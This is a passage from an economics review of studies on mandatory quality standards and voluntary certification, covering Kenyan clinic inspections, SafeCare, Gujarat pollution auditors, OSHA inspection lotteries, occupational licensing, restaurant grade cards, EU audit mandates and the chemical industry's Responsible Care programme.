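Visits to public facilities rose by 19%. Visits to private ones fell by 13%, a drop that could be due to chance, and total use of health care did not fall. The average price per visit was 24% higher across facilities but hardly changed across patients, because most patients go to public facilities, where care is cheap. Patients at unlicensed private clinics paid about 28% more than those in uninspected markets, although the mix of clinics in that group had also changed. Economists expect a mandate to hurt thrifty buyers in this way. Patients in inspected markets were no wealthier on average than those elsewhere, so poorer people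 do not seem to have stopped seeking care. Since 98% of patients were in markets with a public facility, poorer people had an alternative to private clinics. A mandate could hurt them more where there is none.

The posted grade made no detectable difference. Scores rose by 5.4 points with inspections alone and by 4.9 with inspections and a grade. But the Kenyan trial is a weak test of what certificates and public ratings can do when quality is hidden. Few patients noticed the grade, and awareness of it was only 8 percentage points higher than in markets that had none. Patients also seem to have known something about quality already, because private clinics with better scores charged more before the trial began. Bedoya and colleagues suggest that people can see much of what the checklist covers, such as whether a nurse opens a new needle. Still, far more managers than patients knew about the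 grades, and the chance to advertise a good one does not appear to have made clinics try harder.

Better facilities improved at least as much as worse ones. Private facilities with a low predicted risk of closure gained 7.6 points and those with a high risk gained 5.5, though the difference may be due to chance. The largest gains were in buildings, equipment and supplies, even though completing every item in the lowest-cost category would have added 34 points to the average score, enough to escape the threat of closure. Bedoya and colleagues see this as support for Ronnen's model, in which a minimum standard pushes better firms to stay ahead of the firms it forces to improve. The results fit the model only loosely, because its better firms improve by less than the worst, and Bedoya and colleagues call their account of the mechanism speculative. The standard was so demanding that even a good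 clinic could have feared closure, and on-the-spot advice from inspectors may also have helped facilities improve.

The trial did not measure whether higher checklist scores led to fewer deaths or infections, because Kenyan records are too patchy. Even with good records, the paper estimates, a trial might need more than a billion patients in each group to detect a fall in deaths just large enough to justify the cost. Inspected clinics had better equipment, but researchers who watched staff in thousands of consultations found no significant change in infection-control practices such as hand-washing.

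The trial's inspectors were also better than a typical inspectorate is likely to be. The programme picked the top 12 candidates from a training course, gave them tablets and monitored their visits, and complaints of corruption were rare. But because of delays, only 6% of facilities completed the full cycle of three inspections. The effect showed little sign of fading. Scores were 7 points higher in markets where inspections had begun 15 months before the final survey, compared with 4 points where they had begun 11 months before. A permanent system might therefore do more than the trial did, if its inspectors stayed as honest.

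### SafeCare in Tanzania and Nigeria

SafeCare, which began in 2011, adapts international accreditation standards to health facilities in poor countries. Assessors score a facility against the standards and place it at one of five levels. The programme then helps the facility reach a higher level through a written improvement plan, mentor visits, training courses and the chance to apply for a loan. Its designers hoped that better care would attract patients and insurers, whose money would pay for further improvements.

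King, Powell-Jackson and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of a multifaceted intervention to improve clinical quality of care*, recruited 237 for-profit and church-affiliated facilities in Tanzania. They randomly assigned 118 to the full programme and gave the other 119 only an assessment and a short report. Because every facility agreed to take part before learning its group, the trial avoids the selection effect that biases most comparisons of members and non-members. It does not show how facilities that would refuse such a scheme compare with those that join.

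The two main outcomes measured what staff did rather than what equipment they had. Observers recorded 29,608 moments that called for a precaution against infection, such as putting on gloves. Staff took the right precaution in 56.9% of cases in SafeCare facilities and 54.7% in the others. The difference of 2.2 percentage points could be chance, although it became statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for the type of precaution and the patient's age and sex. Healthy fieldworkers also visited undercover and described the symptoms of one of four illnesses, including asthma and tuberculosis. SafeCare facilities treated 27.0% of these visitors correctly, and the others 29.2%. The margin of error for this difference runs from an 8.6-point loss to a 3.1-point gain, so a large improvement is unlikely.

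SafeCare did raise scores on its own standards, by 4.4 points out of 100. King and colleagues mention an earlier randomised trial of hospital accreditation in South Africa that had a similar result. Accreditation scores rose, but other measures of quality hardly changed.

One explanation is that the programme delivered less help than planned. Facilities received an average of 3.1 of the five expected mentoring visits, staff attended fewer than one of the two expected training sessions, and only two facilities obtained a loan. But King and colleagues note that this level of support was not unusual for SafeCare elsewhere in Africa, so the trial is a fair test of the programme as it usually runs.

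The other explanation is that both groups were already under pressure to improve. Nearly all the facilities had a government star-rating inspection during the trial, and managers feared that a poor rating could lead to closure. Scores in the comparison group rose by 8.7 points without mentoring. The trial therefore measures what SafeCare added to a compulsory scheme, which may be much less than it would have achieved alone.

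The trial was also a weak test of the certificate itself, because assessors scored both groups and few facilities earned high ratings. By the end, only nine SafeCare facilities and seven others had reached level 4, and none had reached level 5, so patients and insurers had few high ratings to reward. The main difference between the groups was the help that the SafeCare facilities received.

A rating may also have been a poor guide to the quality of care. Across both groups, facilities with higher ratings were somewhat more likely to treat the undercover patients correctly (a correlation of 0.225), but they were no better at preventing infection. A related study, *Management practices and quality of care*, compared more than 220 private facilities in Tanzania and found that ranking near the top for management, rather than near the bottom, was associated with 48% more correct treatment. Well-managed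 facilities may also have had better clinicians to begin with, and a comparison at one point in time cannot separate the two effects, so adopting good management might not bring the same gain.

The Nigerian government tried SafeCare in public health centres, which had no profits to gain from a better reputation. In *Management, Supervision, and Health Care*, Dunsch, Evans and colleagues (2017) studied 80 of these centres in six states. They assigned 24 centres to receive an assessment, a detailed improvement plan and nine months of support, and another 24 to receive only a training session, an assessment and a short report with general advice. The other 32 carried on as usual.

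Advice alone had no consistent effect. The centres with mentors made large improvements in things their staff controlled, including labelling waste bins, keeping hand-washing supplies in the consulting room and having cleaner toilets. They made no clear progress on things that depended on the federal government, such as a reliable power supply. A year after the support ended, Dunsch and colleagues found that virtually all the gains had disappeared. Many of the staff had left by then, so it is hard to tell whether staff had returned to old habits or those who had adopted the new ones had left.

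The Nigerian trial was too small to detect changes in infections or deaths. Its most useful result is the contrast between advice and supervision, which is consistent with the Kenyan finding that facilities with a checklist but no inspector did not change.

### How far Kenya and SafeCare can be compared

Bedoya and colleagues compare inspections in Kenya with SafeCare in Tanzania, and their figures favour inspection. The inspections raised the checklist score of licensed private and non-profit facilities by 8.8 points, or 23%, while SafeCare raised its own score by 4.4 points, or 8.5%. They estimate that SafeCare cost more than $8,000 per facility, 26 to 28 times as much as the Kenyan inspections.

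SafeCare cost much more per facility than the Kenyan pilot, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The ratio of 26 to 28 uses projected costs of $285 to $309 per facility for a larger Kenyan programme that would spend less on travel and salaries. The pilot actually cost $495 per facility, which lowers the ratio to about 16. The SafeCare figure is also rough, because King and colleagues did not cost the trial. They divided most of a $3.9 million grant by the 466 facilities in the wider programme. Neither figure includes what the facilities spent on improvements, which matters in Kenya because the gains there were largest in buildings, equipment and supplies.

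The effects are even harder to compare. The two scores come from different checklists, so a point on one may not equal a point on the other. The Kenyan figure of 8.8 excludes facilities that closed during the trial, which tended to be weak. Most importantly, the Kenyan comparison group had almost no inspections, while the Tanzanian one had government inspections and feared closure. SafeCare might have had a larger effect in Kenya's uninspected markets, or a smaller one if facilities in Tanzania improved only because mentors helped them prepare for the government's visit.

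The most comparable outcome in the two studies is infection-control practice, which both research teams assessed by watching staff treat patients. Neither team found a clear improvement. Inspection looks better than SafeCare at getting clinics to buy equipment, but there is no evidence that it is better at changing how staff treat patients.

Bedoya and colleagues also estimate that the benefit to patients was worth ten times what the inspections cost. They infer what patients would pay for safety from the higher prices at better clinics. If patients were paying for something else at those clinics, such as a skilled doctor, the benefit would be smaller.

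### Auditor pay in Gujarat

The Kenyan inspectors were public officials whom the clinics could not hire or dismiss. Since 1996, the law in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required certain highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An audit firm could not serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. Despite these safeguards, the regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely used them.

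Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost around 40,000 rupees to carry out. So some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

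- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the average cost of real measurements.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

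Towards the end, the engineers also repeated readings at some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had placed 73% of factories in a narrow band just below the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust and droplets in boiler smoke, but the engineers found only 19% there. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

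Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms served factories under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one, so the improvement was not simply due to better auditors taking over the work. Some distortion remained, as auditors under the new system still put 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, where the engineers found 14%.

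In response, factories under the new system polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings are genuine, since those factories had a record of violations.

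The share of readings within the legal limit rose by a statistically insignificant 2.7 percentage points, probably because the regulator rarely imposed severe penalties for small violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when a reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Factories slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest audit. The dirtiest factories had the most to fear, and they were the ones that cleaned up.

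The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another, because repeat readings do little if factories can still shop for a lenient auditor, and an unchecked auditor could take a higher fee without auditing more honestly. They also have some weaker evidence on accuracy pay. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, although something else could have changed at the same time.

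The Gujarat arrangement resembles Bova and colleagues' "vigilant incentives", which work only if the payment at stake exceeds the cost of diligence. The gap between the best and worst pay in Gujarat was 17,500 rupees, less than the 26,000 or so that Duflo and colleagues estimated the work cost. Auditors also became more truthful in the first year, before there was any bonus. They may have feared losing their certification, or their place in a well-paid scheme, once somebody was checking their readings.

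Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per factory from lower pollution, against costs of $1,300. They ran the trial for two years with research funding. Over a longer period, the engineers might start colluding with the auditors, and a government would need a permanent source of money, such as a levy on all the factories.

Audits were compulsory for both groups, so the trial tests who should choose, pay and check the auditor, but does not show whether making audits compulsory was worthwhile. Its findings could apply equally to voluntary schemes in which clients pay their inspectors. Observational studies have looked for the same leniency in other industries.

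### The comparison these trials leave out

None of these trials compared a mandatory standard with a voluntary certificate in the same kind of market. Researchers could adapt the Kenyan design to do so by assigning some markets to compulsory inspection, others to an optional certificate, and a third group to neither, with the same checklist and equally careful inspectors for both schemes. They would need to measure every clinic in each market, including those that declined the certificate. Letting clinics opt out would do little harm if those that declined were few and already good, but if they were the worst in the market, the average could rise while their patients remained in danger.

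Such a trial would also have to record who evaded the compulsory scheme, and a fair comparison would include them along with those who refused the voluntary one. In Gujarat, about 30% of the factories in the trial submitted no audit in a given year. Some claimed exemption or had closed, but others risked a penalty, and the new system did not significantly change how many failed to submit. In Kenya, more than half of private facilities had no valid licence when the trial began.

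Because factory pollution is an external harm, an optional certificate might do fairly well in a trial among clinics and still fail among factories.

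## Studies of what happened when standards became mandatory

Economists also study natural experiments, in which a rule covered some firms but not other similar ones for reasons such as a lottery, the year a state legislature acted, or a company's size. Most of these studies compare a mandate with no mandate. Only those of restaurant grades and company audits come close to comparing a mandate with a voluntary scheme.

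### Safety inspections by lottery

From 1996 to 2006, the agency that enforces California's workplace safety rules chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 uninspected ones of similar size in the same industry and part of the state. Inspection reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. If both figures are right, the average injury also cost less, so inspections may have prevented serious injuries in particular. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period studied.

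Injury logs can be an unreliable measure of an inspection's effect, because inspectors often find gaps in them and order firms to record more injuries. In testimony to Congress, Levine cited very large factories whose reported injury rates more than doubled in the late 1980s, after OSHA fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records. He and his colleagues used workers' compensation claims instead, since an inspection doesn't give anyone a new reason to file a claim.

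Levine and his colleagues found no sign that inspections put firms out of business. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others. Employment did not detectably change either, and the margin of error, from a 0.5% fall to a 5.8% rise, makes large job losses unlikely. The estimate for sales is much less precise, ranging from an 8.4% fall to an 8.8% rise. Compensation claims averaged about $25,000 per firm per year, so a 26% cut in claims costs saves about $33,000 over five years. The researchers' higher estimate of $98,000 to $197,000 adds indirect costs such as lost production, but they based these on an insurer's survey of executives.

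Levine described the study as equivalent to a clinical trial, but a review by the U.S. Department of Labor rated its causal evidence only "moderate". The researchers knew which firms the agency had drawn but not which others had been in the draw, so they built a comparison group by matching. Some of the matched firms might even have been firms that were drawn but that inspectors decided not to visit. The reviewers nonetheless accepted that inspections caused at least part of the improvement, because injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

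A larger, properly randomized federal study covered 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates, some of which OSHA had picked by lottery for inspection between 2001 and 2010. Arnold Ventures reports in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* that, in the analysis the researchers had committed to in advance, selection for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years, a result that just missed statistical significance. But OSHA inspected only about 80% of the selected workplaces, and it later inspected 24% of those it had not selected. A crude correction for both raises the estimate to about 5% for an actual inspection. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate the effect at 9% over five years. The gap between these figures is large enough that the Californian result may somewhat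 overstate the effect.

Every firm in both studies was already subject to safety law, so the studies, like the Kenyan trial, tested the effect of enforcement. Levine argues that the results are also evidence about the rules themselves, because enforcing expensive and useless rules would have hurt firms without preventing injuries. That inference is fair, but only for rules that firms break until an inspector arrives.

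The national benefit also depends on how many workplaces inspectors reach. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024) says that OSHA and its state partners inspect fewer than 1% of workplaces a year. At that rate, no more than about 5% have had an inspection in the past five years. Even if those workplaces had four times the usual number of injuries, a 9% reduction there would lower the national total by less than 2%. The threat of inspection may also improve other workplaces, but neither study measured that. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could prevent up to twice as many injuries with the same budget if it used machine learning to choose which workplaces to inspect.

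### The first licences for midwives

The effect of a new law is easier to see in a market that had no rules before it. No American state regulated midwives until 1877. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) covers the years from 1900 to 1940, when 22 states began to require midwives to have a licence. The study compared the change in maternal deaths after each law with the change over the same years in states whose rules stayed the same. Licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7% to 8%, with a margin of error that runs from a reduction of about 3% to one of about 12%. States averaged 648 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births over the period, so licensing would prevent about 50 of those deaths.

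Most women then gave birth at home with one doctor or midwife, so that person's skill directly affected the outcome. In a modern hospital, the outcome depends on many specialists, most of whom are already licensed.

States that introduced midwife licensing might also have adopted antiseptics sooner. To test this, Anderson and colleagues looked at deaths from sepsis and tetanus unrelated to childbirth. If general hygiene were the cause, these deaths should have fallen when states introduced midwifery laws, but they did not. Maternal deaths also did not drop noticeably in the year before a law took effect.

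An effect this large is harder to accept in the later years. Before the First World War, midwives attended about 40% of births, so a 7% fall in all maternal deaths would mean a fall of about 18% among their clients. By 1935 they attended at most 13%, and the same overall fall would require deaths among their clients to drop by more than half. Anderson and colleagues note that this is close to a Swedish estimate of 46% for certain causes of death, but the Swedish figure was for replacing untrained attendants altogether. The laws seem more likely to have had most of their effect in the early years.

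Doctors, who competed with midwives, had campaigned for these laws, and some wanted to abolish midwifery altogether. They blamed midwives for childbed fever, although studies at the time found that mothers died more often under a doctor's care than under a trained midwife's. The laws still saved lives, possibly because many of them governed what a midwife did at the bedside as well as who could become one. Mississippi set no exam and judged applicants on character, cleanliness, intelligence and willingness to call a doctor in difficult cases. California required a diploma and an exam, and prohibited midwives from using forceps or giving drugs.

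Stricter rules for people who already need a licence have a poorer record in health care. Anderson and colleagues review several studies of such rules. Air Force recruits from states with the strictest licensing of dentists had no better teeth than other recruits, although basic dental work seemed to cost more in those states. Requiring certified nurse-midwives to work under a doctor's supervision did not affect birth weight or injuries to babies. Where states barred nurse practitioners from prescribing controlled drugs, infant mortality was no lower, but check-ups for healthy children cost more. The basic requirement may prevent the worst practice, so later ones have less to improve.

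### Licences in modern trades

Many American occupations require a licence in some states but not in others. Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, used these differences to estimate how licensing affects workers and customers. Licensing raised wages and hours but reduced employment. Customers valued licensed workers' services more highly, but the extra value offset only 80% of the price increase, leaving customers worse off overall.

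Licensing reduced occupational surplus, the total benefit that workers and customers get from trading with each other, by 12%. Workers bore 70% of the loss and customers 30%. Workers' higher wages made up for only 60% of the cost of getting a licence, including the earnings they gave up to get it. These results fit Leland's prediction that professions set standards too high, but not the idea that everyone in the profession profits. People who were already established when the standard rose may gain, while newcomers pay for the training.

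These results apply to occupations that some states license and others do not. The Minneapolis Fed's *The Negative Value of a Job License* explains that they provide little evidence about medicine and law, which every state licenses. States may well all license those professions because the case for licensing is strongest there.

Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, studied how customers choose tradespeople when they can see both licences and reviews. They used data from an online platform where Americans posted more than a million requests for home improvement work in 2015. The platform displayed tradespeople's licences after verifying them, so the researchers could test whether customers were more likely to choose someone once the licence appeared. Displaying the licence had little effect compared with reviews and prices. The researchers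 also found that states with stricter licensing had less competition and higher prices, but customers there were no more satisfied.

One interpretation is that reviews now do what licences used to do, and the researchers found some evidence that customers treat the two as substitutes. That may be true for punctuality, tidiness and a finish that anyone can inspect. But a customer can't see that the membrane behind the shower tiles is missing, and will still give a five-star rating. Satisfaction is a poor measure of the kind of quality that licensing is supposed to protect. A better test would follow the same jobs for years and count leaks, electrical fires and repairs.

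Kleiner and Soltas's approach has a related weakness. It values licensed work by what customers will pay for it, but customers may overestimate or underestimate what the work is worth. It also leaves out benefits to other people, such as the neighbour downstairs.

### Childcare in rich and poor areas

Quality can rise on average while some people are worse off because they can no longer afford the service. American states, for example, limit how many children each worker in a childcare centre may look after. If a carer costs $30,000 a year, a rule that cuts the number of children per carer from six to four raises staffing costs from $5,000 to $7,500 a child. Parents in a prosperous suburb may pay the difference willingly, but a centre in a poor district may lose so many families that it closes.

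*The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care* (Hotz and Xiao, 2011) followed individual childcare centres and local markets over time to separate the effect of a rule from lasting differences between states. Regulation reduced the number of centres, especially in poorer markets, and raised the quality of care, especially in richer ones. An earlier version, *The Impact of Minimum Quality Standards on Firm Entry* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006), found that the limit on children per carer in particular deterred new centres from opening.

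Whether the rules helped children overall depends on where those without a place went. The harm may be small if they went to a capable grandmother, but if they went to an unlicensed carer with ten other children, the rules left them worse off while improving the remaining centres.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

A rule that requires only disclosure lets businesses keep selling the cheap option. In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurant windows. Before then, inspectors scored restaurants, but diners did not see the scores, and inspectors could not punish a restaurant for violations if it scored above 60 out of 100. Only about a quarter of restaurants would have earned an A.

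*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that restaurant hygiene scores rose after Los Angeles County introduced grade cards, and that customers began to favour cleaner restaurants. Some cities in the county made restaurants post their cards, while others left it to the owner, which allowed a rare comparison of a mandate with a voluntary scheme. Hygiene improved under both, with little difference between them. Owners may have posted voluntarily because diners would suspect a restaurant with no card, as the full disclosure principle predicts. But they may also have expected their city to make posting compulsory soon, in which case some of the improvement under the voluntary scheme was due to the prospect of a mandate.

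The study became famous for a different result, a 20% drop in hospital admissions for food-borne illness. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined that result with more hospital data and new data on illnesses that doctors must report, and the drop did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck southern California before grading began, so illness there was likely to fall afterwards whether or not restaurants displayed a card.

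Without the health result, the main evidence is that inspection scores rose, and scores can rise without kitchens getting cleaner. A restaurant one point short of an A has a strong reason to argue, and an inspector who gives way avoids a dispute. *Mandatory Disclosure, Letter-Grade Systems, and Corruption* (2020), a study of the same Los Angeles inspections, warns that minor details in a disclosure rule's design can lead regulators to serve the businesses they inspect. Leslie himself cautioned that grades might work less well elsewhere. According to Stanford GSB (2005), his university's business school, he thought health insurers, for example, might focus on whatever the grade measured, even if patients needed something else.

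### Compulsory audits and the cheapest acceptable check

Since the 1980s, European Union law has required limited-liability companies to have an outside auditor check their accounts. Member states may exempt private companies that fall below two of three thresholds, for assets, sales and number of employees. Companies just above the thresholds are much like those just below, except that they must buy an audit.

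Breuer, Le and Vetter (2023), in *Audit Mandates, Audit Firms, and Auditors*, used these thresholds to study the kind of audit that companies buy when the law requires one. In Germany, the mandate raised the likelihood that a company had an audit by 63 percentage points. The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) reports that 12% of the small German companies investigated buy an audit voluntarily, compared with 26% to 80% in other countries.

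Among companies with an audit, those just above the threshold were much less likely than those just below it to use one of the Big Four, the largest international audit firms. Larger companies usually favour the Big Four, so the share using them should have kept rising with size. Breuer and colleagues treat a Big Four audit as a sign of quality, but it is only a rough guide, since EY, one of the four, audited Wirecard, the German payments company that collapsed in 2020 after a huge fraud.

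This happens because companies want different things from an audit. Suppose a thorough audit costs €30,000, a basic one costs €10,000, and the law accepts either. A company that borrows from several banks might save €40,000 in interest by showing them a thorough audit, so it buys one without being required to. A family firm with no outside lenders gains nothing from either audit, so it buys one only if the law requires it, and then chooses the basic one. The mandate therefore creates customers who only want to comply as cheaply as possible, and new auditors set up to serve them.

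Other changes in the market also fit this account. Across the EU, according to Breuer and colleagues, a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of companies that must have an audit increased the number of audit firms by 7%, and most of the new firms were small. In Germany, mandates increased the number of auditors but lowered their average pay. The lower pay would make sense if the extra work was simpler and went to less experienced staff, but it would be odd if companies were competing for the same skilled people as before.

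This doesn't mean that the mandate made any particular company's audit worse. Suppose that 20 of every 100 companies just below the threshold buy an audit, ten of them from the Big Four. Just above it, 20 companies make the same choices, and another 63 must buy an audit and all choose a small firm. The Big Four's share falls from 50% to 12%, although no company has switched to a cheaper auditor. The mandate does change how much a lender learns from hearing that a company has an audit. Nearly every company above the threshold has one, so it no longer sets a company apart as it does below, and the lender has to ask who carried it out.

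Breuer and colleagues found no significant benefits from the audit mandate for productivity, tax collection or the well-being of the people it was supposed to protect. Breuer's *How Does Financial-Reporting Regulation Affect Industry-wide Resource Allocation?* compared compulsory audits with the duty to publish accounts. Publication led to more competition and more widely spread ownership. The only effect he found from compulsory audits was a fixed cost that deterred small companies from entering the market.

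### Why some mandates did more than others

Licences control who may enter a trade, whereas workplace inspectors check how a firm operates. That helps to explain why inspections reduced injuries while licences for home improvement work did not make customers more satisfied. But the midwifery laws also imposed licences, and some of the best evidence supports them. Before these laws, anyone could practise, and many of the laws dealt directly with causes of death such as dirty hands and misused forceps. How directly a rule addresses the causes of harm seems to matter more than whether it applies before or after entry. None of these rules sets a legal limit on the harm itself, such as a maximum injury rate.

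Californian firms could not choose a cheaper inspector or pay for a shorter visit. The German mandate lets a company choose any qualified auditor, so it may produce little scrutiny even if every company obeys it. Stricter rules for auditors would help only if somebody checked the auditors' work, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

Harm to outsiders is the strongest theoretical reason for a mandate, but most of these studies could not have detected a reduction in it. Kleiner and Soltas measured gains and losses to workers and customers, and Farronato and colleagues measured customer satisfaction. Licensing electricians could prevent fires in neighbouring flats without making customers any more satisfied, and neither study would have recorded that benefit. The inspection studies came closer because they measured injuries to workers, who were not the firm's customers. In Germany, Breuer and colleagues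 looked for wider benefits and found none, so a mandate may not protect outsiders even when they are at risk.

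## Comparisons of members and non-members of voluntary schemes

Firms usually choose whether to join a voluntary scheme, rather than being assigned by a lottery or a legal threshold. Researchers therefore have to estimate how members would have performed if they had not joined.

Comparing members with non-members can mislead, because the firms that join may have differed from the rest beforehand. Safe firms may join because they can meet the standard easily and want buyers to know, while dangerous firms may join in the hope that membership will reassure neighbours, regulators and perhaps a court. Suppose that some chemical plants emit 50 tonnes of pollution a year and others 100. If only the cleaner plants join, members will pollute half as much as non-members even if the scheme does nothing. If only the dirtier plants join and the scheme cuts their pollution to 80 tonnes, members will still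 pollute 60% more than non-members.

Comparing changes instead of levels solves the problem in this example, because the dirty plants improved by 20% and the clean ones did not improve. But the comparison would be misleading if the dirty plants still had cheap improvements available that they would have made anyway.

The selection effect matters more to a government deciding whether to rely on the scheme than to a buyer choosing a supplier. The government needs to know whether joining made members safer, while the buyer wants to know whether they are safer, whatever the reason.

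### Responsible Care before outside certification

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The reputation of the whole American chemical industry suffered, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 and required every member to adopt it.

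*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, none of which set a limit on pollution. Companies had to keep reducing waste, but could in principle meet that requirement by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the report. The association, whose approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", could expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

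King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, using the reports on toxic releases that American factories must file. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry. Firms that belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 tended to be larger and better known. King and Lenox measured how well known firms were by asking business students which names they recognised. Members also tended to be dirtier than other firms in their branch.

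From 1990 to 1996, members' relative emissions improved more slowly than those of non-members, even after King and Lenox allowed for size and initial pollution. When they used fixed effects, a stricter method that compares each firm with itself before and after it joins or leaves, the gap was no longer statistically significant. This method removes any lasting difference between firms, but its result depends on the few that changed status. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, and more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

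Responsible Care may have affected non-members as well as members. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996, and non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at their old rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outsiders' attention to the firms that had not joined. If so, it reduced pollution among non-members, and comparing members with them understates its benefit.

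*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used instrumental variables to deal with selection. An instrumental variable must affect whether a firm joins but have no other influence on the pollution being measured. For example, if local officials force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company. That pressure should not directly affect pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana, so any associated change in pollution there can be attributed to membership. Another instrument was whether a firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

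They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across all plants, so this increase would offset nearly four years of that decline.

The size of the increase is doubtful. The published study also found that membership raised pollution relative to a plant's size by 15.1%. An earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample, and its main estimates of that effect were only 3% to 5% and could have been due to chance. The draft's margin of error ran from a 2% fall to a 12% rise, so membership is unlikely to have reduced pollution by much. Without the instruments, the draft's estimate was about 20%, which suggests that much of the apparent increase arose because dirtier firms chose to join.

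The instruments also depend on the assumption that they affect a plant's pollution only through its owner's membership in Responsible Care, which may be wrong. If engineers in New Jersey find a cheaper way to reduce pollution, Dow may well use it in Louisiana too, whether or not the company is a member. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's statistical tests gave no reason to reject their instruments, but such tests cannot prove that an instrument is valid.

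In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), the same two economists found that Responsible Care did reduce accidents. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate was only 0.66. The larger estimate used regulatory pressure over pollution as its instrument, but that pressure could itself make a plant safer, for instance by leading it to store less of a toxic chemical. By their calculation, even the smaller reduction avoids $180 million a year in losses.

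Companies have a stronger self-interest in preventing accidents than in reducing routine pollution. An accident can destroy a company's plant and, as Bhopal did, damage the reputation of its whole industry, while routine pollution mostly harms other people. This might explain why the programme did better on accidents.

### When certification became compulsory for members

In 2002, the association announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, explain that by then the law covered 75% of the original Responsible Care activities, up from 13% in 1988. Certification began in 2005, and all members had to complete their audits by the end of 2007.

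Auditors visit a company's headquarters and some of its facilities, and the company must renew its certificate every three years, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Management System Certification*. Kuraray, a member, puts the requirement at 30% of its American sites, including the headquarters, in *Responsible Care® and the American Chemistry Council*. Under that rule, an auditor could skip most of a company's plants in any three-year cycle.

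The new requirement applied to all members, including those that would never have volunteered for an audit. In the published version of their study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared the change in emissions at members' plants with the change at other chemical plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no discernible effect of certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect.

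One reason may be that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing goals, not how much it polluted. A company with modest goals and tidy records could pass. Certification also overlapped with the law, so it had less to add. Members had three years' notice, so some may have improved before 2005, which would make the effect of certification look smaller than it was.

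### Workplace safety and environmental management

OHSAS 18001 was a voluntary standard for managing health and safety at work, and the basis for its successor, ISO 45001. Like Responsible Care, it dealt with procedures and set no maximum injury rate, but it required outside certification from the start. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined records from some of the world's largest certification bodies with official injury figures for American workplaces. They estimated the selection effect separately from the effect of certification.

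The standard attracted workplaces that already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. A buyer could therefore take the certificate as a sign of a safer supplier even if certification had not improved safety.

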